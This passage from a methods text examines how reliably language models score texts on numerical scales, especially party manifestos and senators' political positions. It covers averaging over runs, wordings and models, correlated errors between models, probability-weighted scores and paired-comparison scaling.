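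The models also used the answer options poorly on those severe questions. A stronger answer should have a higher threshold than a milder one, but the estimated thresholds were out of order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well with one another about violence, with an alpha of 0.76, so high agreement between models doesn't show that a scale's steps work.

On a left-right scale, the equivalent of severity would be a tendency to place every text further left or further right than other raters do. The hate speech results don't show which way a given model would lean.

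*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) found under-scoring in a very different setting. GPT-4.1 read comments written by about 10,000 baseball fans after a game and estimated the rating, from 0 to 10, that each fan had given the experience. Its estimates were about one point too low on average, even though the rank correlation was 0.86 and three runs gave the same score 87% of the time.

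| Fan's own rating | Average error of the model |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | +1.20 |
| 3–6 | −1.23 |
| 7–8 | −1.64 |
| 9–10 | −0.76 |

Some error at the ends of the scale is unavoidable, since nobody can overestimate a 10 or underestimate a 0. The errors in the middle are more informative, because if the model had only avoided extreme numbers, it would have had little reason to lower the ratings between 3 and 6.

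Hong, Potteiger and Zapata added an instruction not to penalise isolated complaints too heavily in a follow-up, *The signal is the ceiling* (2026). The share of estimates within one point of the fan's rating rose only from 67% to 69%, and switching to the newer GPT-5.2 brought it back to 67%. The content of the text mattered much more. The share was 83% to 86% for clearly positive texts and 42% to 44% for texts that mentioned problems such as queues or parking.

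Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4.1 may have learned from online reviews that complaints go with low ratings, which a better prompt could partly correct. Alternatively, the text may leave out the writer's overall opinion, which no prompt can recover. Some fans who rated the day a 10, for example, wrote mainly about the parking. Hong and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations.

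These ratings aren't political either, but a politician who supports a policy overall and spends a speech criticising its details would pose a similar problem. Models don't always score too low. In the study of workplace tasks, four of the 33 combinations gave higher scores than the workers did.

### Is poor numerical reasoning to blame?

In work first presented in 2023, O'Hagan and Schein listed "flawed numeric reasoning" and the use of inconsistent scales separately among their reasons to distrust political scores from language models. The distinction has become more important since. Doing arithmetic, comparing numbers and expressing a judgement on a scale are different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

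Even the open models in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) no longer had much trouble with simple arithmetic. They got between 98.5% and 100% of additions and subtractions right, whether they used multi-digit tokens or, as one did, wrote single digits.

Small models had more trouble comparing numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models with seven or eight billion parameters on pairs of numbers in different notations. A simple classifier could usually identify the larger number from a model's internal activity, but the model's written answer was wrong much more often. Comparing numbers could matter when a prompt includes earlier scores as reference points, though a political scale normally uses only one notation.

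The best language models now prove research-level theorems, so a general inability to reason about numbers is no longer a plausible explanation for their poor use of scales. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check, the choice between a 62 and a 65 for a speech has no right answer unless someone has defined what the numbers mean. A prompt that labels only the two ends of a scale leaves most of them undefined. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the bar exam essays only two different grades, even though its written reasons were coherent legal analyses.

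In tests by Kim and colleagues, more capable models generally gave more consistent scores across scales, but there were large exceptions. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 94% of Llama 3.1 70B's scores moved by more than a tenth of the range, compared with 16% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

Experiments on models' internal components suggest that judging a text and choosing a number are partly separate steps. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced which components of five open models affected a rating from 1 to 5 and which affected a verdict in words on the same text. Components in the middle and later layers contributed to both, while other components close to the output turned the result into either a number or a word. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into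 a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Feldhus and colleagues describe the shared part as a continuous signal, and could raise a rating from 3 to 4 by gradually strengthening it. This qualifies the comparison with a thermometer, because these models do seem to have something like a graded quantity inside them, even though the numbers they write do not reliably reflect it. None of the five tasks involved political positions, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters.

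In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score news summaries from 1 to 5 and recorded the models' internal activity just before the answer. A simple statistical model used this activity to predict expert ratings of coherence, with an alpha of 0.68 for both language models. The models' own scores reached 0.50 and 0.59. Predictions from internal activity also did better in most other comparisons, although Gemma's own scores were better for factual consistency.

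The comparison gives the statistical model an advantage, because it had learned from 1,280 expert ratings and could adjust to how the experts used the scale. The language models had only a written description of the scale. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this adjustment, rather than from information that was in the language models but missing from their scores.

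## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Researchers often deal with inconsistent scores by averaging several of them. This reduces errors that differ from one answer to the next, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. An error that recurs in every answer remains unchanged in the average, so how much averaging helps depends on what the researcher varied between answers.

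### The variance of an average

Suppose a researcher asks one model to place one text, using several wordings of a prompt and running each wording several times. Each score is then the sum of four parts:

score = true position + model error + wording error + run error

"True position" here means the position the researcher wants to measure. It excludes recurring errors, which a "true score" in classical test theory can include. The model error is the same in every answer. The wording error is the same in every run of one wording but differs between wordings. The run error varies from run to run.

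Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*. An average over *P* wordings with *R* runs each contains *P* wording errors and *P* × *R* run errors, so:

variance of the average = wording variance ÷ *P* + run variance ÷ (*P* × *R*)

The model error doesn't vary, so it has no place in this formula. It moves the average itself.

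In an invented example on a scale from 0 to 100, the wording errors have a standard deviation of 6 (variance 36) and the run errors have a standard deviation of 4 (variance 16). The model also places the text 5 points too far to the right.

| Design | Variance | Spread (standard deviation) | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 run | 36 + 16 = 52 | 7.2 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 1 wording, 20 runs | 36 + 0.8 = 36.8 | 6.1 | 5 | 7.9 |
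| 5 wordings, 4 runs each | 7.2 + 0.8 = 8 | 2.8 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 20 wordings, 1 run each | 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 | 1.6 | 5 | 5.3 |

The spread is how much the average would vary among researchers who each chose their own wordings. The total error is the root mean squared error, which combines spread and bias.

Averaging 20 runs of one prompt reduces the spread only from 7.2 to 6.1, because all 20 answers share the same wording error. Averaging four runs of each of five wordings also takes 20 answers, but it reduces the spread to 2.8. Averaging does not reduce the bias, which is 5 in every row and accounts for most of the total error once the spread is small.

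Twenty runs of one prompt can also give false confidence. A researcher who has only those answers finds a standard deviation of 4 points and calculates a standard error of 4 ÷ √20, or 0.9 points. The actual spread is almost seven times as large. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar gap in real data from applications to safety and ideology, where the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also allowed for the choice of prompt and model.

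For a fixed number of answers, the formula always gives the smallest error when each wording is used once. But it is hard to write 20 wordings of a question without changing its meaning, and without repeated runs the researcher can't separate wording error from run error. The formula also treats the wordings as a random sample of all acceptable ones. If every wording contains the same loaded phrase, averaging does not reduce the phrase's effect.

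### Averaging over runs, wordings, texts and models

| Averaged over | What shrinks | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one prompt | The effect of random draws | Errors caused by the wording, the text or the model |
| Wordings | The effect of a particular phrasing | Errors that the model makes under every wording |
| Texts by one author | Peculiarities of single texts | Shifts that affect all the author's texts |
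| Models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that the models share |

Some designs combine these. O'Hagan and Schein, for instance, used 1,000 shuffled lists of senators and so averaged over both the order of the names and the random draws.

Averaging over many texts reduces the effect of variation between them. If the scores of a senator's tweets scatter around the senator's usual position with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 tweets has a standard deviation of 2. Le Mens and Gallego used this approach for senators, with one prompt and a temperature of zero. If the wording of their prompt shifted every tweet's score six points to the right, it shifted every senator's average by the same amount, however many tweets they included.

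A uniform shift like this doesn't affect a ranking of the senators, but it affects a comparison with scores from another prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) separates the two cases using generalizability theory, a method from psychology for dividing variance among its sources. Some of the variance from prompt wording comes from prompts that raise or lower all scores together, and some comes from prompts that change the order of the texts. Only the second kind counts as error in a ranking, but both count when the level of a score matters. Variance from the choice of model divides the same way.

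### Temperature zero and heaped answers

Repeating a prompt at a temperature of zero adds almost nothing, because nearly every run gives the same answer. In the earlier example of a model that answers 30, 35 or 40, twenty runs at a temperature of 1 would average 32.5, give or take 0.75, while any number of runs at zero would average 30. Messing warns that this setting hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. Only a benchmark can help to show whether 32.5 is closer than 30 to the text's true position. If the provider reveals the probability of each answer, a researcher can also calculate the 32.5 from a single run.

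Random variation between runs can make the average more accurate when a model favours round numbers. Suppose a model's estimate for a text varies between runs around an average of 67, and the model always rounds it to the nearest ten. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 1, it rarely falls below 65, so almost every run gives 70 and the average answer is 69.8. If the standard deviation is 4, about 31% of runs give 60, 67% give 70 and 2% give 80. The average answer is then 67.1, much closer to 67, although single answers vary more.

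Averaging over texts reduces the error from rounded scores in the same way, provided that the scores fall on several different round numbers. Rounding to the nearest ten causes errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, which falls to 0.3 in an average of 100 tweets.

Averaging can't correct heaping that pulls answers in one direction. Llama 3.3 70B rated most campaign adverts either 1 or 8 for negativity. If it gives an 8 nearly every time to an advert that belongs in the middle of the scale, the average will also be close to 8.

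### How to tell when more runs are wasted

A small pilot study can show how many runs are worth paying for:

1. The researcher takes a sample of texts and runs several wordings several times on each, at the temperature planned for the full study.
2. The variance among runs of the same wording on the same text, averaged over all texts and wordings, gives the run variance.
3. For each text, the researcher averages the runs of each wording and calculates the variance of these averages. Subtracting the run variance divided by the number of runs leaves the wording variance.
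4. The researcher puts both variances into the formula and compares designs.

In the invented example, with five runs per wording, the averages in step 3 would have a variance of about 39.2. Subtracting the part due to run error, 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2, leaves the wording variance of 36. For a single wording, going from one run to five reduces the spread from 7.2 to 6.3, and an unlimited number of runs would reduce it only to 6.0. It is reasonable to stop adding runs once run error makes up less than about a tenth of the remaining variance, which here happens at five runs. Any further budget is better used on new wordings or models.

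Kishore works through a larger example with simulated data. Three models rate 120 short texts from 0 to 5, using four wordings and five runs of each. Agreement between runs of the same model and wording looks excellent, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. The table shows how reliably the ratings rank the texts when wordings and models also count as sources of error.

| Design | Answers per text | Reliability |
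|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 model, 1 run | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 wording, 1 model, 5 runs | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 wordings, 1 model, 1 run | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 wording, 3 models, 1 run | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 wordings, 2 models, 1 run | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 wordings, 3 models, 1 run | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 wordings, 3 models, 5 runs | 60 | 0.94 |

With one wording and one model, reliability would reach only 0.80 even with unlimited runs. Because Kishore chose the variances, the table can't show whether wordings or models matter more in practice. Reliability also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the researcher only wants to know how these three models rate the texts, differences between the models no longer count as error, and the reliability of the 12-answer design rises from 0.93 to 0.98.

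Kishore also built a bias into the simulated scores, so that the models gave longer texts higher ratings than people did. None of the reliability figures revealed this bias. It raised them, because all the models gave the same texts higher ratings and the calculation counted this as a real difference between texts.

Real data confirm that repeated runs can add little precision. Messing had three models judge the safety of 141 chatbot replies. The choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and disagreements between models about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Using three wordings and three models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many model calls. Using five wordings, three models and eight runs of each cut it by only a further 5% and took 120 times as many calls as one run with one wording and one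 model.

Researchers also need more runs when the items they are comparing are close together. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) measured how many brands models named in reply to various questions. When the comparison covered different models and questions, reliability was 0.84 with one run and 0.96 with five. When it covered only five versions of the same question put to Gemini, reliability was 0.27 even with five runs. The best estimate was that reaching 0.80 would take 56 runs, but the data were also compatible with 19 runs or with no number being enough. Similarly, a political researcher can expect to need more runs to score the moderates of one party reliably than to score a whole parliament.

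### Eighteen scores for each party position

Benoit and colleagues calculated every position as an average in their study of party manifestos, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2025. They used 235 manifestos in 21 languages from elections between 1989 and 2019, for which experts had also placed the parties. The study covered six issues: taxes and public spending, social policy, immigration, the European Union, the environment, and decentralisation of power to the regions.

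GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote an English summary of every manifesto's position on each issue. Each model then scored all three summaries, which made nine scores. Benoit and colleagues ran the scoring twice, once without worked examples and once with them, so each position was the average of up to 18 scores. The full process produced 25,380 answers, cost about $1,100 and took three days.

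They had first tried sending whole manifestos straight to the scoring stage, in a test with 16 manifestos. The share of "NA" answers rose from 5% to 46% for Claude, from 24% to 50% for Gemini and from 19% to 31% for GPT-4o. The models evidently had trouble finding short passages on an issue in a long document. The correlation with the experts fell from 0.79 to 0.52 for GPT-4o but hardly fell for Gemini.

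Each of the scale's seven points had a description. On taxes and spending, 1 stood for high spending paid for by high taxes, 4 for a balance, and 7 for minimal spending and very low taxes. An earlier trial of the experts' 11-point scale, with labels only at the ends, gave consistently worse results. Since that scale had more points as well as fewer descriptions, the trial doesn't show which difference mattered.

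The test of nine wordings combined three introductions, such as "You are highly intelligent", with three encouragements, such as "This will be fun!" It produced 2,592 scores for 16 manifestos. Only 157, or 6%, differed from the score that most of the nine wordings gave, nearly always by one point. About half of the 157 came from close splits, where the best answer may have been between two whole numbers. Because Benoit and colleagues compared the scores directly, they would have noticed a wording that shifted every party's score. Averaging over such wordings would have gained them little, and they used a single one. However, all nine kept the same descriptions of the scale points, so the test doesn't show how different descriptions would have affected the scores.

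The first four columns of figures in the table are correlations, and the last two are intraclass correlations.

| Issue | Single scores and experts | Average of 18 and experts | Same, three months later | Two halves of an expert panel | A model and its own rerun | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Social policy | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
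| Immigration | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| European Union | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Environment | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Decentralisation | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On the first four issues, the averages' correlations with the expert placements ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. As a benchmark, Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split the experts in one survey into two random halves and correlated the halves' average placements. These correlations were around 0.90 for most issues, which the researchers treat as the upper limit for any model.

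The real limit is higher because each half contains only half the experts, so its average has more random error than the full panel's. For taxes and spending, the two halves correlate at 0.88, and correcting for panel size gives an expected correlation of about 0.94 between two full panels. By the square-root rule, a measure with no random error could reach a correlation of about 0.97 with a full panel. The models therefore did about as well as half a panel of experts, which is impressive for the price but leaves some room for improvement.

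Averaging helped most where single scores were worst, raising the correlation for the environment from 0.66 to 0.75. The best combination of one summarising and one scoring model reached 0.88 for taxes and spending and 0.92 for social policy, slightly above the averages of 0.87 and 0.90 from the same run. But a researcher needs the expert placements to identify the best combination, while averaging doesn't require them.

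Decentralisation is the clear exception. Experts placed parties across the whole range, although nearly all the manifestos favoured decentralisation and the Manifesto Project's hand coders found hardly any sentences against it. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the experts probably considered things that parties leave out of their manifestos. If so, the models may have read the texts correctly, and averaging more of their scores would not make them match the experts'.

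The choice of summarising model also mattered for this issue. Scores based on Claude's summaries correlated with the experts at 0.41 to 0.50, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for those based on GPT-4o's. The average of all 18 scores correlated at 0.38, lower than using Claude's summaries alone. When a manifesto had no explicit statement on an issue, GPT-4o often inferred a position from the party's general ideology, which may explain the poor result for its summaries. Averaging over scoring models can't correct this, because all three scorers read the same summary. Positions grouped by scoring model correlated with each other at about 0.86, but those grouped by summarising model correlated at only 0.50 to 0.69.

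The last two columns of the table show that models from two companies agreed with each other about as well as one model agreed with its own rerun three months later, even though two of the three models had been updated in between. Little of the disagreement was therefore specific to one model, and a score from another company's model added about as much as a rerun.

Benoit and colleagues then repeated the analysis with three models that have downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. On the first four issues, each model's scores correlated with the experts' at between 0.84 and 0.89. The average of the three correlated with the original average at between 0.92 and 0.96 for every issue except decentralisation, where it was 0.78. This is encouraging for replication, but the two groups of models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the experts.

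To check whether the models were recognising parties by name, they also had GPT-4o rescore the summaries with the names removed. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99.

A final test used 23 coalition agreements, for which no expert placements exist. Most theories of coalition bargaining predict that a government's agreed policy lies between the positions of its member parties. This was true of 64% of the models' positions and 38% of those from hand coding. For decentralisation, hand coding did better, with 61% against 43%.

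### When models make the same mistakes

If the errors of *k* models each have the same variance and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average error is:

variance of the average = variance for one model × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*)

The variance of the average of *k* models is the sum of their *k* variances and the *k* × (*k* − 1) covariances between pairs, divided by *k*². With nine uncorrelated models, the average has 11% of the variance of a single model. If the correlation *r* between models is 0.5, 56% remains, so the typical error is still three quarters as large as for one model. At that correlation, adding more models could never bring the variance below 50%.

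The table applies the formula to three correlations that researchers have measured.

| Task | Error correlation | Variance left with 3 models | With 9 models | With any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| Classifying pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 59% | 46% | 39% |
| Rating job applicants | 0.65 | 77% | 69% | 65% |
| Forecasting | 0.77 | 85% | 80% | 77% |

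*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli calculated that the nine models provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference, and having the models write out their reasoning made their errors more similar.

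Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.39 on average) than between models from the same company (0.44). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

The second figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study had twenty models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions and compared their ratings with human ones. The correlation of 0.65 is for a typical pair of models from different companies. More accurate models shared more errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may improve each score but make the average less useful.

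The forecasting figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared three models on 568 questions. It cites earlier research that puts the usual range for people at 0.1 to 0.3. All these correlations probably overstate how much the models' judgements have in common. If a human rating is wrong, every model that gave the right rating appears to make the same error, and an unpredictable event makes every forecaster wrong.

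None of these tasks involves political positions, but the manifesto study allows a rough estimate for them. If two models' scores correlate with each other at *c*, and each correlates with the experts at *ρ*, the parts of their scores that are unrelated to the expert placements correlate at (*c* − *ρ*²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²). For taxes and spending, this is (0.91 − 0.67) ÷ (1 − 0.67), or about 0.73. For the other issues, it ranges from 0.57 for the environment to 0.86 for social policy. This suggests that models depart from the experts in much the same ways, though some of these departures aren't errors, because the models scored manifestos and the experts judged parties.

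More scores would not have helped Benoit and colleagues much. An average score's correlation with the experts' scores should equal a single score's correlation with them divided by √(*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ *k*), where *k* is the number of scores averaged and *c* is the typical correlation between them. For the environment, this is 0.66 ÷ √(0.76 + 0.24 ÷ 18), or 0.75, which matches what they found. An unlimited number of such scores would raise it only to 0.76.

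An error correlation doesn't capture every shared error. If all the models placed every text five points too far to the left, the correlation between their errors would be unaffected, but their average would be five points off. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found a shared political error in a related task, judging the sentiment of sentences about politicians. The models rated sentences more positively when they were about left-libertarian politicians and more negatively when they were about right-authoritarian ones. The pattern was the same in all the models and languages tested, so averaging over them would preserve it.

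Whether combining models seems worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. Messing used three models and five wordings to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The averaged ratings agreed with the human votes 72.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for business plans. Ratings pooled over models, prompts and assigned roles were closer to experts' judgements than single ratings were.

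A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In one of Kohli's tests, the majority vote of nine models was right 77.7% of the time and the best model 84.2%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Averaging scores is different from taking a vote, but shared errors limit both.

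Combining models is therefore a sensible default for a researcher who cannot tell which model is best. Three or four models whose errors differ are more useful than many similar ones. By Kohli's formula, nine models with an error correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 2.6. Lowering the correlation to 0.20 would raise it to 3.5 with the same number of models. A researcher needs some texts with human scores to find out which models' errors differ.

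## Scoring by answer probabilities and by paired comparisons

A model that scores speeches on a scale such as 1 (left) to 9 (right) can give two speeches the same score even though its answer probabilities for them differ.

| | Probability of 5 | of 6 | of 7 | of 8 | Most likely answer | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Speech B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5.6 |

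At a temperature of zero, both speeches get a 6. The probability-weighted score also counts the less likely answers:

weighted score = sum of (number × its probability) ÷ sum of the probabilities

For speech A, this is 6 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.1 = 6.5, and for speech B it is 5 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.6 = 5.6. The division changes nothing here because the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, a model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't on the scale, such as a word that could begin a sentence, and the division corrects for this.

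### One run in place of many

If the model scored speech A many times at a temperature of 1, about 60% of the scores would be 6, 30% would be 7 and 10% would be 8, for an average of about 6.5. The weighted score gives that average from a single run, while an average of 20 runs would still vary by about 0.15 points.

This shortcut works only if the answer is a single token. In the earlier example, the model writes two-digit scores one digit at a time. Its answer at a temperature of zero is 65, but the weighted average of its four possible scores is 68. To calculate that average, the researcher needs the probabilities of the second digit after a 6 and after a 7, but a single run provides only one of these sets.

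*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested weighting on a task unrelated to politics. Four models judged pairs of chatbot replies, and the researchers compared the judgements with people's preferences. Weighted scores were more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored each reply separately from 1 to 9 without giving explanations, weighting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% and the small Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

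Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely answers were tied for 17% of the pairs and Llama's for 35%. Wang and colleagues counted each tie as half right, while the weighted scores got 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's right. Using a finer scale instead of weighting did not eliminate ties, since GPT-4o still tied on 20% of the pairs when it could use any number from 1 to 99.

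Ornstein and colleagues applied the same idea to words when they used GPT-3 to score the British manifestos. They scored each sentence by subtracting the probability GPT-3 assigned to "Liberal" from the probability it assigned to "Conservative". A sentence with probabilities of 0.1 for "Liberal" and 0.7 for "Conservative" would score 0.6. The manifestos' average scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.92 for economic policy and 0.80 for social policy.

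Because these scores come from labels, they reflect the model's confidence that a sentence is conservative more than how conservative the sentence is. A modest but clearly conservative call for lower taxes could score as high as a demand to abolish the welfare state. A numerical scale at least lets the model score the two differently.

### Overconfident models and hidden probabilities

Weighting answers by their probabilities changes a score little if the model puts almost all the probability on one answer. For a sarcastic tweet congratulating the US Supreme Court, GPT-3 gave the label "Negative" a probability of 77%, while GPT-4 gave it 99%. Ornstein and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a single label a probability above 99% for over 70% of the tweets in their study. They attribute this to the further training that makes models better at chat.

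Newer models differ in how often their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Denney and DiGiuseppe had models compare pairs of European parties and found that 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B. They cite research in which a simple temperature adjustment largely corrected overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. For example, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.91 and 0.09. If these are the probabilities of the answers 6 and 7, the weighted score rises from 6.01 to 6.09.

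Overconfidence therefore distorts the distances between scores more than their order. A text with a weighted score of 6.01 still ranks above one with 6.00, although the gap between them means little. Llama 3.3 70B's scores for campaign adverts showed this pattern.

Many companies also restrict access to the probabilities. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, most services that report them list only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. OpenAI lists at most five for GPT-6 Luna, too few to cover a 1-to-9 scale, and none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic reports no probabilities.

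A cut-off list of token probabilities may do little harm, because the missing numbers are the least likely ones. Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o to score campaign adverts from 1 to 9. They report that for typically more than 90% of texts, at least one of the nine numbers was missing from the 20 tokens OpenAI listed. GPT-4o's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human benchmark, as did those of Qwen 2.5 72B, whose probabilities were fully available.

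JEV, a commercial model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, returns a probability for every answer option the researcher supplies instead of writing text. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that its probabilities were better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's on all eight tasks they compared, meaning that they more closely matched how often the answers were right. They were not consistently better calibrated than Qwen3.8-27B's. JEV was also less accurate than GPT-6 Luna on the manifestos and speeches from the Le Mens and Gallego study, so its main advantage for this purpose is convenience.

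Written reasoning also limits the benefit of weighting. Once a model has written that a speech is "moderately conservative", its score is largely settled. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's answer probabilities, on a range from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Weighting improved accuracy by 4.0 percentage points without an explanation and by 2.3 with one. The weighted score reflects only the explanation the model happened to write, so a researcher who wants reasoning has to average over several runs.

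### Paired comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A researcher can also avoid numbers by asking a model which of two texts is further to the right. Psychologists have long found that people are better at comparing two items than at placing one on a scale, which is why Robinson and colleagues used pairs to collect their human judgements.

The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into scores:

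chance that A is picked over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

| A's score minus B's score | Chance that A is picked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Software searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If a model picks speech B over A 73% of the time and C over B 73% of the time, scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C fit both results. With those scores, the model should pick C over A 88% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, a single dimension doesn't describe its choices well.

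Unlike written numbers, paired comparisons use no number scale, so the model cannot favour certain numbers and the choice of scale cannot affect the results. A tendency to judge every text as more right-wing than it is also has no effect, because it applies equally to both texts in a pair. But the resulting scores are only relative. They can show that one speech is to the right of another, but not whether either is right of centre. Scores from separate batches are comparable only if some texts appear in both.

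In paired comparisons, the distances between scores measure how consistently the model chooses. If it always picks the Republican as more conservative than the Democrat, any sufficiently large gap between the parties fits the data, and the formula alone would make the gap infinite. Statistical corrections produce a finite gap, but its size depends partly on the correction used.

Using the language model's probability for each choice reduces this problem, since a choice made with a probability of 0.95 implies a larger gap than one made with 0.6. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model that uses these probabilities. This method requires access to the probabilities, and overconfident probabilities would exaggerate the gaps.

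### Order effects

Models may favour a text because of its place in the prompt or the label attached to it. Licht and colleagues show how strong this can be with one pair of texts, which they presented in four ways:

| Position of text A | Label of text A | Probability that the model picks A |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Text 1" | 0.996 |
| First | "Text 2" | 0.301 |
| Second | "Text 2" | 0.803 |
| Second | "Text 1" | 0.651 |
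| Average | | 0.688 |

With the usual layout, the model appears certain that text A is more extreme, but swapping only the labels makes it pick the other text. Licht and colleagues averaged the four probabilities, while Wang and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. These corrections double or quadruple the number of prompts.

### How many pairs are enough

With *n* texts there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, which makes 4,950 for 100 texts and 499,500 for 1,000, but researchers can leave most of them out. Robinson and colleagues cite a target of *n* × ln(*n*) pairs, or about 460 for 100 texts and 6,900 for 1,000. They collected 934 pairs for their 100 arguments.

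The pairs must link all the texts. If a researcher compares Democrats only with Democrats and Republicans only with Republicans, the two sets of scores can't be placed on a common scale. Pairs of similar texts are especially useful, since the result of comparing very different texts, such as a socialist speech and a far-right one, is known in advance. Robinson and colleagues chose their pairs using the models' direct scores, and in about a third of the pairs both texts scored within the same ten-point range.

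Denney and DiGiuseppe estimate that scaling by pairs takes about 20 times as many calls as scoring each text once. The extra calls are now affordable for names or short texts. Their party comparisons with GPT-6 Luna cost $0.008 per 1,000 at OpenAI's discounted rate, so 15,000 would cost about 12 cents. Comparing long speeches costs much more because every prompt contains two of them.

### Scaling US senators by pairs

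Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, applied paired comparisons to the 102 people who served in the Senate during the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021). They chose this method partly because ChatGPT often returned incomplete or inconsistent lists, or refused, when asked to rank all the senators.

Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names, parties and states of two senators and asked which was more liberal "based on past voting records and statements". For two Republicans, they asked which was more conservative, because the model tended to answer that neither was liberal. The model usually replied with a paragraph, and a second prompt extracted the name. If the model didn't pick one, each senator got half a win. They ran all 5,151 pairs three times at a temperature of 1 and computed Bradley-Terry scores from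 the results.

The scores were highly reliable, correlating at 0.997 or higher between any two of the three repeated rounds. For comparisons between a Democrat and a Republican, asking who was more conservative instead of more liberal gave almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.997).

The correlation with DW-NOMINATE was 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. The overall figure is not very informative, because the prompt named each senator's party. O'Hagan and Schein had obtained similar correlations, overall and within each party, by averaging direct scores from a version of the same model. They studied a different Congress, so the results can be compared only roughly, but they provide no evidence that paired comparisons were more accurate.

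DW-NOMINATE was in ChatGPT's training data, so the model could have repeated its scores. Wu and colleagues argue that it did more than that, because senators' positions in the two rankings differed by 8.3 places on average. Bernie Sanders was the most liberal senator in the model's ranking, while DW-NOMINATE places him closer to the centre because he sometimes votes against his party. Mitch McConnell was the second most conservative senator in the model's ranking and the 38th in DW-NOMINATE.

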